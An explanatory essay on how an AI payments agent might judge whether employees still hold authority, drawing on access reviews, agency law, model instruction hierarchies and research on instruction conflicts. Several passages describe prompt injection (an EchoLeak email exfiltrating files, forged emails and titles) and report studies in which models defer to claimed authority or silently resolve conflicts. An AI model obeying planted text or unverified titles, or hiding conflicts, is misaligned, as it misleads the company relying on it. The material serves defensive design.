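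A revocation can also change a person's actual authority. If the reviewer has the right to decide who may change bank details, revoking Dana's permission is a decision by the company and ends any authority she still had. An approval can also confer authority, but only if the reviewer has the right to confer it. Dana's new manager in procurement doesn't have that right, so clicking "Approve" doesn't override the rule that procurement staff may not change bank details.

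### Reviews with help from AI

Vendors of identity software have started using AI to make reviews quicker and better informed. In September 2025, Microsoft previewed its Access Review Agent, saying that reviews were often a "checkbox exercise" in which people approved long lists with little context. The agent collected facts about each person and used a fixed scoring formula to recommend approval or denial. A language model then wrote a short justification and answered questions in a chat with the reviewer, who made the final decision.

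Microsoft's list of the facts that went into the score included whether the person had signed in, whether their employment had ended, how closely they were connected to others with the same access and whether the system had processed a job change for them in the past 30 days. The job-change check could have helped in Dana's case, at least for a month. But the agent could handle only reviews with up to 35 decisions. After feedback from customers, Microsoft announced that it would remove the preview on March 27, 2026, and use what it had learned in its ordinary reviews. By April 1 the agent's section had been removed from the company's manuals, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), which tracks edits to them.

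SailPoint lets companies have every permission that gets a favourable recommendation marked "Approved" before the reviewer has looked at it, though the reviewer can change the answer before signing off. Okta shows reviewers machine-learning recommendations by default from the feature's general release in August 2026, unless a company hides them or turns them off (*How to Hide or Disable Access Certifications Governance Analyzer Recommendations and Insights*). Okta tells reviewers to use the recommendations as a supplement to their own judgement (*Governance analyzer*).

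Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (2023) pointed out that these recommendations, which compare people with their peers, work only if the staff directory is accurate. Suppose the directory still lists Dana in accounts payable and Omar in his old department. The software would find that Dana's listed colleagues can all change bank details and recommend that she keep her permission. If an administrator had just given Omar the same permission manually, the software would find that his listed colleagues lack it and recommend removing it. An agent that consulted both the directory and the review would count the same error twice.

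Microsoft's agent also used the decisions from previous reviews, so one careless approval could have made the next more likely. Its final decisions went into the system under the reviewer's identity, so someone reading the log later would see a person's name on an approval that the person might simply have accepted from the software.

The students in the experiment did not follow suggestions blindly. Baumer and colleagues regrouped their answers by whether the preselected option was correct. The share of excessive permissions after the review was 17.8% with correct suggestions and 23.8% with wrong ones, a modest difference. But the students could check the suggestions against the department's description. A manager who knows little about a permission may well rely on the software more, and several specialists in the study worried about this.

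The closest randomized trial of an AI agent in this field is about a different task. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports a trial in which 162 identity administrators worked on rules that set conditions for signing in, and those with the agent's help were faster and more accurate. Managing such rules is technical work, while judging whether Dana should still have a permission requires knowledge of her job and her company's decisions, which may not be in any system the AI can read.

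### Which approvals deserve more weight

A careful approval can be good evidence. The experiment's participants approved about 88% of the legitimate permissions and 24% of the excessive ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. If a real reviewer did as well in a company where 22.8% of permissions were excessive, an approval would raise the probability that a permission is valid from 77% to about 93%. An agent therefore needs to find out whether the reviewer considered a particular permission about as carefully as the participants did or just clicked through a long list.

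A written reason helps if it is specific. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that when a company required a note for each permission, a reviewer typed question marks in every box to get past the check. "Needed for work" is hardly better. "Covering for Omar until his access arrives" gives the agent a fact it can verify and indicates when the reason will no longer apply.

An approval is also stronger evidence if the reviewer knew both what Dana's job is now and what the permission allows, or if her manager and the owner of the finance system approved it separately. A reviewer who revoked several permissions and left a reason for each was probably distinguishing between good and bad ones, while one who approved 300 in four minutes and revoked none probably wasn't. Revoking none doesn't by itself show a careless review, because the team's permissions may all have been in order.

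The date of an approval is most useful when an agent compares it with the date of the requester's last job change. If somebody approved Dana's permission ten days before her move, the approval was correct at the time but has no bearing on her authority now. Oracle's *Understanding Reviewer's Actions for Effective Access Reviews* describes reviews that start automatically when an employee's department or manager changes. Such a review would have put Dana's old permissions in front of a reviewer just as her new job made them doubtful. An approval from that review would be better evidence than one from a routine campaign, if the reviewer knew the rule about procurement staff.

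## How the law treats authority that has ended without notice

Judges have already worked out what happens when someone keeps acting for a company that has withdrawn their authority. These rules are part of agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines an "agent" as a person who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Dana was the company's agent in this sense when she ran accounts payable, and the suppliers and banks she dealt with were "third parties". An AI agent that receives her request is more like a third party, because it has to decide whether to rely on her authority. To avoid confusion, this section calls Dana an employee and uses "agent" only for the software.

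### Actual authority

An employee has actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to, based on what the principal has communicated to them. The principal can communicate through other people. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) describes a company board that approves a rent discount. The board's secretary circulates a memo within the company, and a rent clerk who gets a copy has actual authority to grant the discount. The finance director's email appointing Omar works the same way.

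Actual authority extends to whatever the task requires. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy fuel for the trip but not a games console. The casebook also reprints a Nebraska case in which a man handled the paperwork when his mother entered a nursing home. The court decided he had authority to sign the forms required for admission, but not an optional agreement to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court.

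Under the Restatement, a principal's revocation takes effect when the employee has notice of it. Authority also ends when circumstances should lead the employee to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Kleinberger's example is a buyer who let his phone battery run down and missed a text telling him to use a different ship. He had reason to know of the new instruction, so he no longer had authority to use the first ship.

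Dana knows she left accounts payable 90 days ago, so her actual authority to change bank details has ended, even if the computer system still lets her change them. But if the company had decided on a Monday to move her and not told her until Friday, she would have kept that authority until Friday, and a staff record dated Monday would have shown the change too early.

Dana could also regain authority without anyone saying so. Kleinberger describes a service station owner who knows that her mechanics give regular customers a discount and has never objected. The mechanics therefore have actual authority to continue. Dana might have a similar argument if the finance director knew she was still changing bank details and let her continue, although the company's rule prohibiting it would count heavily against her. A leftover permission that nobody has noticed doesn't help her, because nobody can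 consent to something they don't know about.

### Apparent authority

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. In another of Kleinberger's examples, an art collector writes to an auction house to say that a broker will bid for him. He later tells the broker not to bid but forgets to tell the auction house. If the broker bids anyway and wins, the collector has to honour the bid. Under the Restatement, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends (lawyers call this lingering authority), until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

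Kleinberger distinguishes the right to commit a principal from the power to do so. The broker had only the power, so the collector owes the auction house the price but can claim against the broker. Similarly, if Dana agreed new payment terms with a supplier who had dealt with her for years and had not heard about her move, the company might well have to honour them.

Apparent authority exists only if the principal did something to create that appearance. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for US juries, it can never arise solely from the acts of the person who claims it. Stanford CIS (2006) describes a case in which the railway company CSX sold rail cars to a man who used another company's email domain. His check bounced, and the other company denied that he had ever worked there. The court decided that the email domain alone was not enough to give him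 apparent authority.

A job title can be enough to create apparent authority if it has a settled meaning. Kleinberger writes that a "purchasing agent" has apparent authority to make ordinary purchases, while the title "vice president" on its own confers none, because it means different things in different companies. By this reasoning, permission to change suppliers' bank details is better evidence of authority than a company email address, because it is specific to the task. Dana's permission, however, dates from her old job.

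### When someone has to check

A third party cannot rely on apparent authority if it has reason to believe that the authority is missing and fails to make the inquiries a reasonable person would make. Lawyers say that such a third party is "on inquiry". They often call this a "duty of inquiry", which Kleinberger finds somewhat misleading because a third party that doesn't ask only loses the right to rely on appearances. In one Minnesota case, a contractor's president wrote to a supplier denying that the company owed it money. A vice president later acknowledged the debt by phone and signed a guarantee. The court held that, after the president's letter, the supplier should have questioned whether anyone else could reverse his position.

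Bergson (2026) reviews recent English decisions in *Tacking fraud* and concludes that a third party needs to check an agent's authority only when something they know gives them reason to. In *Giwa v JNFX* (2025), the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a third party must always make reasonable inquiries before relying on apparent authority. In an earlier case about a bank that had received the proceeds of a fraud, the judges set the threshold for inquiry at a "serious possibility" that someone else had a right to the money. A mere possibility was not enough, but the bank did not have to think it probable.

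Bergson acknowledges a possible objection that if being on inquiry means having failed to ask what a reasonable person would have asked, a trigger may be unnecessary, because a reasonable person might always ask something. He replies that the courts have consistently required a trigger. (He has argued this side professionally, as one of Barclays' barristers in the *Philipp* case, discussed below.) His reply is convincing for a bank clerk handling thousands of payments, but less so for an AI agent that can look up an employee's current department in a second. A reasonable person with that ability would probably use it before every change to a supplier's bank details, and phone the finance director only if the lookup raised a doubt.

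### Philipp v Barclays Bank

The UK Supreme Court's fullest recent account of these rules for banks is *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In 2018, a fraudster posing as an investigator persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move their savings into "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice and told staff to send a total of £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her each time to confirm. She lost the money and sued, arguing that Barclays should not have followed her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her.

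The five judges unanimously held that Barclays had no such duty. Mrs Philipp had given the instructions herself, so the customer had clearly authorized the payments. The judges allowed only a smaller claim to continue, about whether the bank should have tried sooner to recover the money after she reported the fraud.

To explain why, Lord Leggatt had to account for earlier cases in which the instructions came from a customer's representative. In one, a company's chairman, the only person authorized to sign for its account, told an investment bank to send the company's money to his other businesses. The bank paid despite obvious signs of fraud, and the court held it liable. Lord Leggatt reasoned that no sane person gives a representative authority to defraud them, so the chairman had no actual authority for those payments. Such a representative usually still has apparent authority, because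 the customer has told the bank to accept his instructions. But if the bank has reasonable grounds to believe he is defrauding the customer, it must hold the payment and check that the customer authorized it. If it pays without checking and the instruction turns out to be unauthorized, it cannot take the money from the customer's account.

This account of representatives was only part of the court's reasoning, since Mrs Philipp had not used a representative. It also concerns dishonest representatives, and Dana may be honest. However, the wider rule Lord Leggatt drew on applies whenever a third party has reason to believe that someone lacks authority, whatever that person's motives.

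The judgment quotes a list of factors that may affect how much checking is reasonable:

- the standing of the corporate customer
- what the bank knows about the person signing
- the amount
- the need for speed
- any unusual features
- the scope and means for making inquiries

Mrs Philipp's own situation falls outside the duty to verify authority. If a forged email tricked Omar into entering a fraudster's account number, he too would be deceived but authorized, so checking his authority would not reveal the fraud. The court left open what a bank should do when it knows something the customer doesn't. It suggested that a bank with a reliable warning from the police, for example, might be right to pause, tell the customer and ask whether to go ahead. An AI agent that noticed something odd about the supplier's email could do the same for Omar.

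### When refusing is the mistake

A bank must also carry out valid instructions promptly. The UK Supreme Court cited a New Zealand case in which the bank Westpac refused to make a payment because it believed the payment would assist a breach of trust. Westpac's belief might have been reasonable, but it had no defence when the customer sued because there was no evidence of actual wrongdoing. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court settles the scope of the bank customer relationship* points out that a bank can also be liable if it pauses to check a suspicious instruction that turns out to be valid, unless regulations or its contract protect it.

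US rules on powers of attorney, documents in which one person authorizes another to act for them, are more forgiving of honest mistakes in both directions. The Mississippi Secretary of State has published the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for US states, with its official comments. Under the act, someone who accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith can rely on it even if it has ended, as long as they don't actually know it has. They can also ask the representative to certify the facts under penalty of perjury.

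The Uniform Power of Attorney Act was written to make powers of attorney easier to use. In a 2002 survey, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting them accepted, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. Under the act, a person presented with a power of attorney generally has seven business days to accept it or ask for further proof. If they wrongly refuse, a court can order them to accept it and pay the other side's legal costs. However, they may refuse if they believe in good faith that the representative lacks authority.

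### Does this apply to an AI agent inside the company?

These rules mostly settle who bears a loss after something has gone wrong. If an auction house relies on a broker whose authority has ended, it is fair to make the collector pay, because he could have told the auction house that the broker no longer acted for him. When the company's own AI agent relies on Dana, there may be no outsider to protect, and the company bears the loss either way, so apparent authority cannot justify her request. The rules on inquiry are more useful because they describe how a careful person acts before the outcome is known.

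A clerk in the same office is a closer comparison. Under the Restatement, employees must act only within their actual authority and follow lawful instructions from the principal and the people it designates. Dana is no longer one of those people for supplier accounts. But a clerk's own actual authority depends on what the clerk reasonably believes the company wants, so a clerk who has not been told about Dana's move and has seen no sign of it can follow her instructions without doing anything wrong.

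A company might tell its AI agent to obey anyone on the permission list. Peter Watts, a legal scholar, argues similarly that a bank's customer directly authorizes the bank to follow a named person's instructions, so the bank should do so unless it knows that the person is acting dishonestly or is wilfully blind to it. This would simplify the bank's job and reduce wrongful refusals. A post on Oxford Law Blogs likewise contends that apparent authority is not relevant to a bank's position in these cases. Lord Leggatt disagreed. He held that, unless the customer has expressly said otherwise, such an arrangement does not cover instructions that the person has neither actual nor apparent authority to give. Likewise, a company that gives its AI agent a permission list presumably wants it to obey the people who should be on the list, unless the company has clearly said that the list is final.

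It is also unclear whether an AI agent should count as knowing what the HR department knows. The West Virginia Legislature's *Notice; knowledge*, the state's version of a Uniform Commercial Code rule, supports a qualified yes. An organization has notice of a fact for a particular transaction once the fact reaches the person handling it, or once it would have reached them if the organization had reasonable routines for passing on important information. Such routines would probably have brought news of Dana's move to the system that pays suppliers within ninety days.

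The power of attorney act takes the opposite approach. An organization lacks actual knowledge of a fact if the employee handling the transaction doesn't know it, even if colleagues do. But the West Virginia Legislature's *Acceptance of and reliance upon acknowledged power of attorney* makes an exception for transfers of land when the principal has filed a notice of termination with the county clerk. Land buyers can be expected to check the county's records. It seems fair to expect an AI agent to check a staff file it can open, but if HR records the end of someone's authority in a file the agent can't open, the company's routines are at fault.

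### Dana and Omar

Suppose Dana makes her request the day after her move, when every record still lists her in accounts payable. An AI agent that has checked those records would have no reason to doubt her. Carrying out the request would still be over-compliance, but the agent's mistake would be reasonable.

After 90 days, the agent may be able to see that Dana works in procurement, that the company forbids procurement staff to change bank details, or that the finance director has announced Omar's appointment. Any of these gives it reason to check her authority. The factors in *Philipp* also favour checking, since a wrong account number could divert large payments and someone in finance can usually answer quickly. Dana's assurance would not resolve the doubt, which is about whether the company still authorizes her.

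Omar has actual authority even though no system shows it. Kleinberger explains that actual authority depends on what passes between the principal and the person acting for it, so it doesn't matter whether a third party knows about it. In one of his examples, a coal broker buys coal in his own name for a power company, and the power company must honour the contract even though the seller had never heard of the company. If Omar agrees terms with a supplier on his first day, and they are within the limits of his job, his employer must honour them too.

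This doesn't help the AI agent recognize Omar's authority. If the agent has only his word, he has no apparent authority, and the agent has good reason not to act yet. The finance director's email would change that, because it comes from someone entitled to speak for the company. The agent should look for such a message or ask the director before it refuses. Omar's missing permission is much weaker evidence than the president's letter in the Minnesota case, because the president had decided to deny the debt and nobody at Omar's company has decided to refuse him anything.

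## How AI models are told to rank the people who instruct them

The company that trains a model gives it rules about whom to obey. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026, and OpenAI published the current Model Spec, its equivalent document, on October 29, 2026. Both rank the possible sources of instructions. If Dana's company builds its payments agent on one of these models, the agent starts with that ranking, and the company adds its own instructions.

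### The two rankings

A language model receives a conversation as one long text, split into messages that are each marked with a role. Roles include "system" or "developer" for the business that set up the agent, "user" for the person typing, and "tool" for the output of a search or another program. An instruction hierarchy is a rule that messages in some roles outrank messages in others.

Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators, and users. A party's role in the conversation determines which of these it is, so an Anthropic employee who builds an application with Claude counts as an operator. Anthropic ranks highest, but *Understanding Principals*, part of an unofficial online edition of the constitution, explains that Anthropic's decisions are the ones it reaches through its official processes. Someone who merely claims to write on Anthropic's behalf doesn't get that rank. In Dana's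 company, likewise, the finance director's appointment of Omar counts because the company gave the director the right to make it. An appointment by someone who merely used the title "finance director" would not count.

OpenAI assigns an authority level to every rule in the Model Spec and every instruction a model receives. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels from highest to lowest as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Users can explicitly override user-level rules. Guidelines are weak defaults that hints in the context can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

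Since September 2025, OpenAI has told its models to prefer reversible actions, and to minimize and disclose irreversible ones. The new version did move this rule from root level to user level. Mowshowitz disliked the change, but reported that, according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. It could matter in a company, because the user who waives the rule may not own what is at risk. For example, Dana could tell the agent not to worry about side effects when it changes the supplier's account number, although the supplier file belongs to her employer. A company that wants the agent to stay cautious should say so in its developer-level instructions, which outrank Dana's.

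### Several users with different responsibilities

Anthropic's constitution allows users to have authority over different things. If an operator explains how to prioritize its users and what authority each has, Claude should generally follow those instructions. In Anthropic's example, one user is in charge of a project's design and another is in charge of its resources. Anthropic compares this arrangement to a complex human organization.

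This is closer to how companies work than a single ranking is. A vice president of marketing is senior to Omar but has no authority to change a supplier's bank details. Dana's company could tell the agent that the accounts payable manager decides on bank details and procurement decides which suppliers to use. The agent would then know what the holder of each post may decide, but it would still have to find out who holds the post.

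In its 2025 rules for agents, OpenAI compares the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The model may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on the permitted actions and costs. That works well when someone asks an agent to book their own holiday. In a company, though, Dana might agree to a scope that includes changing bank details when she has no right to approve such changes, and the agent could make them while staying within that scope.

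### Approvals that someone passes on

Suppose Dana's scheduling agent tells the payments agent, "The finance director has approved this change." Under Anthropic's rules, if an AI agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and relaying the approval adds no authority to it. Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information, particularly if the action is harmful or irreversible.

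The rule covers relays by AI agents, but the reasoning applies equally to a person. If Dana herself writes that the director has approved the change, she is reporting an approval she could not give. The report may be true, and the agent can check with the director.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new version adds two related points. A model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly, so a payments agent that may not change an account number shouldn't ask another agent to change it. A model also should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI was writing about cases like an angry email that the user may come to regret, but the principle is useful here too. An agent may be nearly certain that the finance director would approve Omar's request, but this is only a prediction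 until the director approves it or the agent finds that Omar's appointment already covers it.

### Text with no authority of its own

Both developers separate the people who may instruct a model from the text it encounters while working. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), quoted passages, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. An October 2025 revision allowed a model to treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Similarly, under Anthropic's rule, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

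These rules protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, an attacker could easily steal money from a payments agent that obeyed every email it found. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called EchoLeak, in which a malicious email overrode a system's instructions and extracted confidential files without anyone clicking on anything.

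The trouble is that much of the best evidence about Omar is in text of this kind. Suppose the company wrote the agent's instructions four months ago and included the sentence "Dana is our accounts payable manager." The agent now has three pieces of text to deal with:

| Text | Where it comes from | Its rank as an instruction | Does it match the facts today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana is our accounts payable manager" | The company's setup instructions | High | No |
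| "I manage accounts payable, please update this account" | Omar's message | Middle | Yes |
| The finance director's email appointing Omar | A search of company email | None | Yes |

The most outdated statement ranks highest. An agent that used the ranking to decide whom to believe would side with Dana and give no weight to the only message from someone entitled to make the appointment.

The agent can avoid this by separating instructions from statements of fact. The company's instruction to let its accounts payable manager change bank details still stands. The sentence naming Dana is a record of who had the job when it was written, and it can become outdated. The director's email can be good evidence that the record is out of date without outranking the company's instructions. If the same email ended with "and pay the attached invoice today", the agent would have no duty to obey that part.

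If an agent lets an email change whom it treats as having authority, a forged email can mislead it, which is another form of prompt injection. Before relying on such an email for something like a bank account change, the agent should confirm that it came from the director's account or contact the director through an address it already has.

Neither developer offers much guidance for cases where a role has changed since the operator correctly described it. OpenAI's October 2026 version adds a subsection called "consider context carefully", but Newsroom America describes it as covering the use of conversations, memories and other evidence to understand people's intentions and preferences. An agent could do this and still not know whether Dana is allowed to have what she wants.

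### How well models follow the rankings

Even a complete set of rules would help only if models followed them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as one to answer in JSON (a structured data format) and another to answer in plain prose. One instruction came from the system and the other from the user, and software checked which one the model obeyed. All eight models followed these instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, but when there was one, the share of answers that followed the system ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

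The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of the system role. Moving an instruction into the system role made Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, follow it over the other instruction 45 percentage points more often, but made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B do so 29 points less often. Within the Gemma 4 family, the benefit grew with model size, which is some reason to expect larger models to do better.

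Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, looked more closely at why models follow one instruction over another. A system message differs from a user's message in its position, its role and often a label such as "Operator policy". The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied how the model received it. Claude agents wrote 1,080 scenarios from a guide, and the researchers reviewed them. In each scenario, up to five instructions conflicted, for example about how to name a field or where to save a file. The instructions came from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool result or a note saved in an earlier session. The researchers ran 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and scored 1,887,356 replies. Twelve of the models could run with extended reasoning on or off, which made 26 combinations of model and setting.

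The order of the instructions made a large difference. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%, and the models followed the later message more often in 16 of the 26 combinations. If Dana and Omar both write to the agent about the same supplier, such a model might favour whoever wrote last, regardless of their jobs.

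The system role did little to protect an instruction from being overridden by a later one. An operator's instruction that came first lost most of its conflicts with a later one in all 24 combinations involving Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. With OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, it won most of the conflicts in which the models acted at all. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, a policy that came first in the real system message won less often than the same words in a user's message with a label attached, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations.

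Laddha and colleagues also tried numbering each instruction by priority and telling the model that the lowest number wins, which is roughly like a company writing down which employee decides what. The smallest Qwen model followed the rule about half the time, and a 27-billion-parameter one followed it 94% of the time with extended reasoning off. At that rate, an agent that met 50 such conflicts a month would get about three wrong. Even with only two priority levels, the researchers ruled out that any of the models followed the ranking in 95% of usable replies.

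These experiments used formatting and file-handling instructions so that software could score the results without human judgement. A model that ignores an instruction about commas might be more likely to follow one about payments. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. The results are a good reason for a company to test its own agent, but the company can't use them to predict that agent's error rate.

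### The pull of a title

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared the official ranking with the social signals people use, testing 120,000 prompts that each contained two conflicting instructions. In some, one instruction came from the system and the other from the user. In the rest, both were in the user's message, which described them so that one sounded more important: a CEO against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, or a majority against a minority.

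Zeng measured how strongly the words of each instruction pushed the model towards the first word of its answer. The system's instruction had at least as much influence as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's had at least as much as the minority's in 71%. When the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, the system's instruction, which was expected to prevail, did so about 11% of the time, compared with about 72% for the majority's. The model registered more open conflict between system and user than between majority and minority, even though it resolved that conflict in the expected direction much less often.

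Zeng published these figures only for the majority and minority prompts, because the three social framings gave similar results, so they are indirect evidence about job titles. They also come from a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system least in the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Other models would probably show a smaller gap. Layout may also explain part of the gap. The social prompts had both instructions in one message, and Laddha and colleagues found that models usually follow the first instruction in that case. If the CEO's instruction tended to come before the intern's, its position would have helped.

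Other experiments also suggest that claims of authority can sway models without any verification. Laddha and colleagues cite work by Geng and others in which phrases like "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did. They also cite a study by Kumar and Chopra in which seven of eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers to trivia questions when a note from a supposed "verified source" backed a wrong answer.

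One likely reason is that a model gets information about who is speaking from the same stream of text as everything else. Laddha and colleagues mention studies of models' internal representations in which planted text registered as the role it imitated. A bank clerk can compare a customer's signature with a card on file, but a model receives "From the CEO" and the request that follows it in the same way. Unless the agent looks something up, it can judge the claim only by its wording.

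### Conflicts that the user never hears about

An agent that isn't sure whether to follow Dana or Omar could mention the problem, but models often don't. In the pairwise conflicts that Laddha and colleagues ran, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. The researchers counted these replies by searching for typical phrases, so they may have missed some.

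In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when neither of two conflicting instructions outranks the other. They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing personalities in the same prompt, such as helpful and cautious, or risk-seeking and risk-averse. They tested eight pairs, each with 20 tasks, and the models answered every task three times under each version of the prompt. Another AI model judged the answers.

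When the researchers asked directly whether the two personalities were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers. When the models were given an ordinary task, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, half the answers didn't mention any tension, and only 7% stated that the model couldn't satisfy both demands. The models took one side in 45% of answers, compromised in 30%, kept the two views separate in 23% and refused in 2%. Of the compromises, 35% still leaned towards one side. When a buyer's interests conflicted with a seller's, the models sided with the buyer far more often.

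Silence is sometimes acceptable in this setup. A person with mixed feelings about risk doesn't have to explain them before giving an opinion on a horse race. But if Dana and Omar gave the payments agent different account numbers for the same supplier, the agent would be at fault if it picked one without telling anybody. Lee and colleagues tested personalities, not people, so their percentages don't apply to that case, but the gap between what a model can recognize when asked and what it volunteers probably does. A company could therefore ask the agent directly, before any sensitive change, whether it has read anything conflicting about who is responsible for that change.

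### Reading "Accounts Payable Manager"

Suppose Dana's email to the agent ends with her name and "Accounts Payable Manager". Her email program adds this signature automatically, and she may have forgotten to update it. Omar could truthfully sign with the same title, and a fraudster could easily type it too. The title is therefore weak evidence of who holds the job. But it resembles the "CEO requires" label, so a model may give it a lot of weight.

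The company directory is better evidence than an email signature because the requester usually can't edit it, but it may be months old. If the company's email system fills in signatures from the directory, finding the same title in both places is no more informative than finding it once. The agent should identify the requester by the account they logged in with, then look for the date of the last change to the title and any later announcement about the post. It should also read the rule on who can change bank details, since a "manager" may not have that right.

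A company can test whether titles sway its agent by borrowing the method of Laddha and colleagues. It would send the same request from the same test account, with the same records available, and change only the signature. An agent that checks authority properly might look up more records when it sees a title, but it should reach the same decision once it has read them. If adding "Accounts Payable Manager" turns a refusal into a payment, the agent is basing its decision on the title.

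Training the agent to ignore titles would create the opposite problem. The agent may first see evidence of Omar's appointment in his new signature, while the directory still shows his old job. The signature alone doesn't justify changing a supplier's account number, but it gives the agent a specific claim to check, and the finance director's email would confirm it.

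## How to weigh signals that disagree

When Dana asks the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the company's systems give conflicting evidence about her authority. The directory still lists her as accounts payable manager and she still has the permission, but a purchasing project that started last week lists her as its buyer. Each of these is an authority signal, an observable fact that bears on whether a requester has authority. Counting the signals would wrongly favour Dana by two to one. The agent has to estimate how much more likely each signal is if she has the authority than if she doesn't, and check whether any signal merely repeats another.

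### What each signal is evidence of

Nobody has measured the ten signals below side by side. The speeds and errors are estimates, based on failures that auditors and researchers have documented and on how each record is normally created. A ticket is a task in a work-tracking system, and a rota is a schedule of who is on duty.

| Signal | What it is evidence of | How fast it follows the facts | Who can alter it | Which way it errs |
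|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory title | The post HR last recorded | Days to months | HR, directory administrators | Favours the previous holder of a post over the new one |
| Manager field | Who last supervised the person | Weeks to months, slower after a reorganization | HR, directory administrators | Sends questions to a former manager |
| Permission held | Somebody once granted it | Days for a grant, months or never for a removal | System administrators | Permits too much after a move, too little before a grant arrives |
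| Recent use | What the person actually does | At once | The requester, by using the permission | Makes habits look like rights and misses rare duties |
| Change log | When a record changed, and what changed with it | At once after the record changes, not after the fact does | Normally only the software | Misses moves that nobody has recorded |
| Review approval | A reviewer did not object on a certain date | Every quarter or year | The reviewer | Permits too much |
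| Review revocation | A reviewer thought the permission unnecessary | Every quarter or year | The reviewer, or an automatic rule | Sometimes removes a rightful permission |
| Ticket or rota | Who should be doing a task now | Hours to days | Team leaders, often the requester too | Permits too much if a task stays open, misses informal swaps |
| Resource owner's confirmation | What the company wants now | At once | The owner | Wrong if the owner has changed or answers in a hurry |
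| Requester's own claim | What the requester believes, or wants the agent to believe | At once | The requester | Permits too much if the requester is mistaken or lying |

Few of these signals directly show authority. A title shows what post someone has, but the agent still needs the company's rule about what someone in that post may do. The manager field is mainly useful for finding someone to ask. The owner's confirmation comes closest to settling the matter, but it takes a busy person's time, so an agent can't request it for everything.

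The signals that update quickly are mostly ones that the requester can influence. Omar's name on this week's payments rota may be the first record of his new job in any system, but if everyone in the department can edit the rota, it is also the easiest record to fake.

### How a confirmed record ages

Suppose Dana's manager confirmed her title 90 days ago, the day before she moved, and the agent knows only about the confirmation. It can estimate how likely the title is to be correct today from how often people change posts. Heinrich and Klier, in *A Novel Data Quality Metric for Timeliness Considering Supplemental Data* (2009), define the timeliness of a stored value as the probability that it still matches the facts. If values go out of date at a constant rate, then

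P(still holds) = exp(−rate × age).

Assume that 15% of staff change post each year. The rate is then 0.163 a year, because exp(−0.163) is 0.85. A title that somebody confirmed 90 days ago is 96% likely to hold. After one year the figure is 85%, and after two years 72%. (Putting 0.15 straight into the formula, as Heinrich and Klier's description of the rate suggests, gives 74% after two years, which is close enough for most purposes.)

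If people leave posts at a constant rate, someone who has been in a post for ten years is as likely to leave next month as someone who started in the spring. The agent can then measure time from the last confirmation that the person held the post, without knowing when they started. In practice the rate isn't quite constant, since few people leave in their first weeks and nearly all trainees on six-month placements leave on schedule.

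Heinrich and Klier use other facts about the person to adjust the probability. They worked with a German financial services company that had many customers on file as students, often years after they had enrolled. National statistics suggested that, among customers who had started economics or social science courses five and a half years earlier, about 34% of those who had gone to a university would still be students, but only 10% of those who had gone to a university of applied sciences. A company could likewise assume that trainees' job records go out of date at a much higher rate than managers' records.

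The formula describes a value that nobody corrects, such as a review approval or a sentence in the agent's setup instructions. HR does correct a directory, if slowly. Out of 1,000 people whose titles somebody confirmed 90 days ago, about 39 will have moved. If HR has updated four out of five of their titles, only eight of the 969 unchanged titles are wrong, or less than 1%. An agent can use that lower figure only if it has evidence of how reliably HR makes corrections. Otherwise, 4% is the safer assumption.

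### What one sign of a move does to the estimate

Suppose 40% of people who have left accounts payable have an entry like Dana's purchasing project, and 2% of those still there have one, perhaps because they are helping procurement for a week. The entry is then 20 times as likely if Dana has moved as if Dana has stayed.

A 96% probability that she is still in her post is the same as odds of 24 to 1. The single entry in the project file divides those odds by 20, leaving 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. Whether the agent should act at 55% depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

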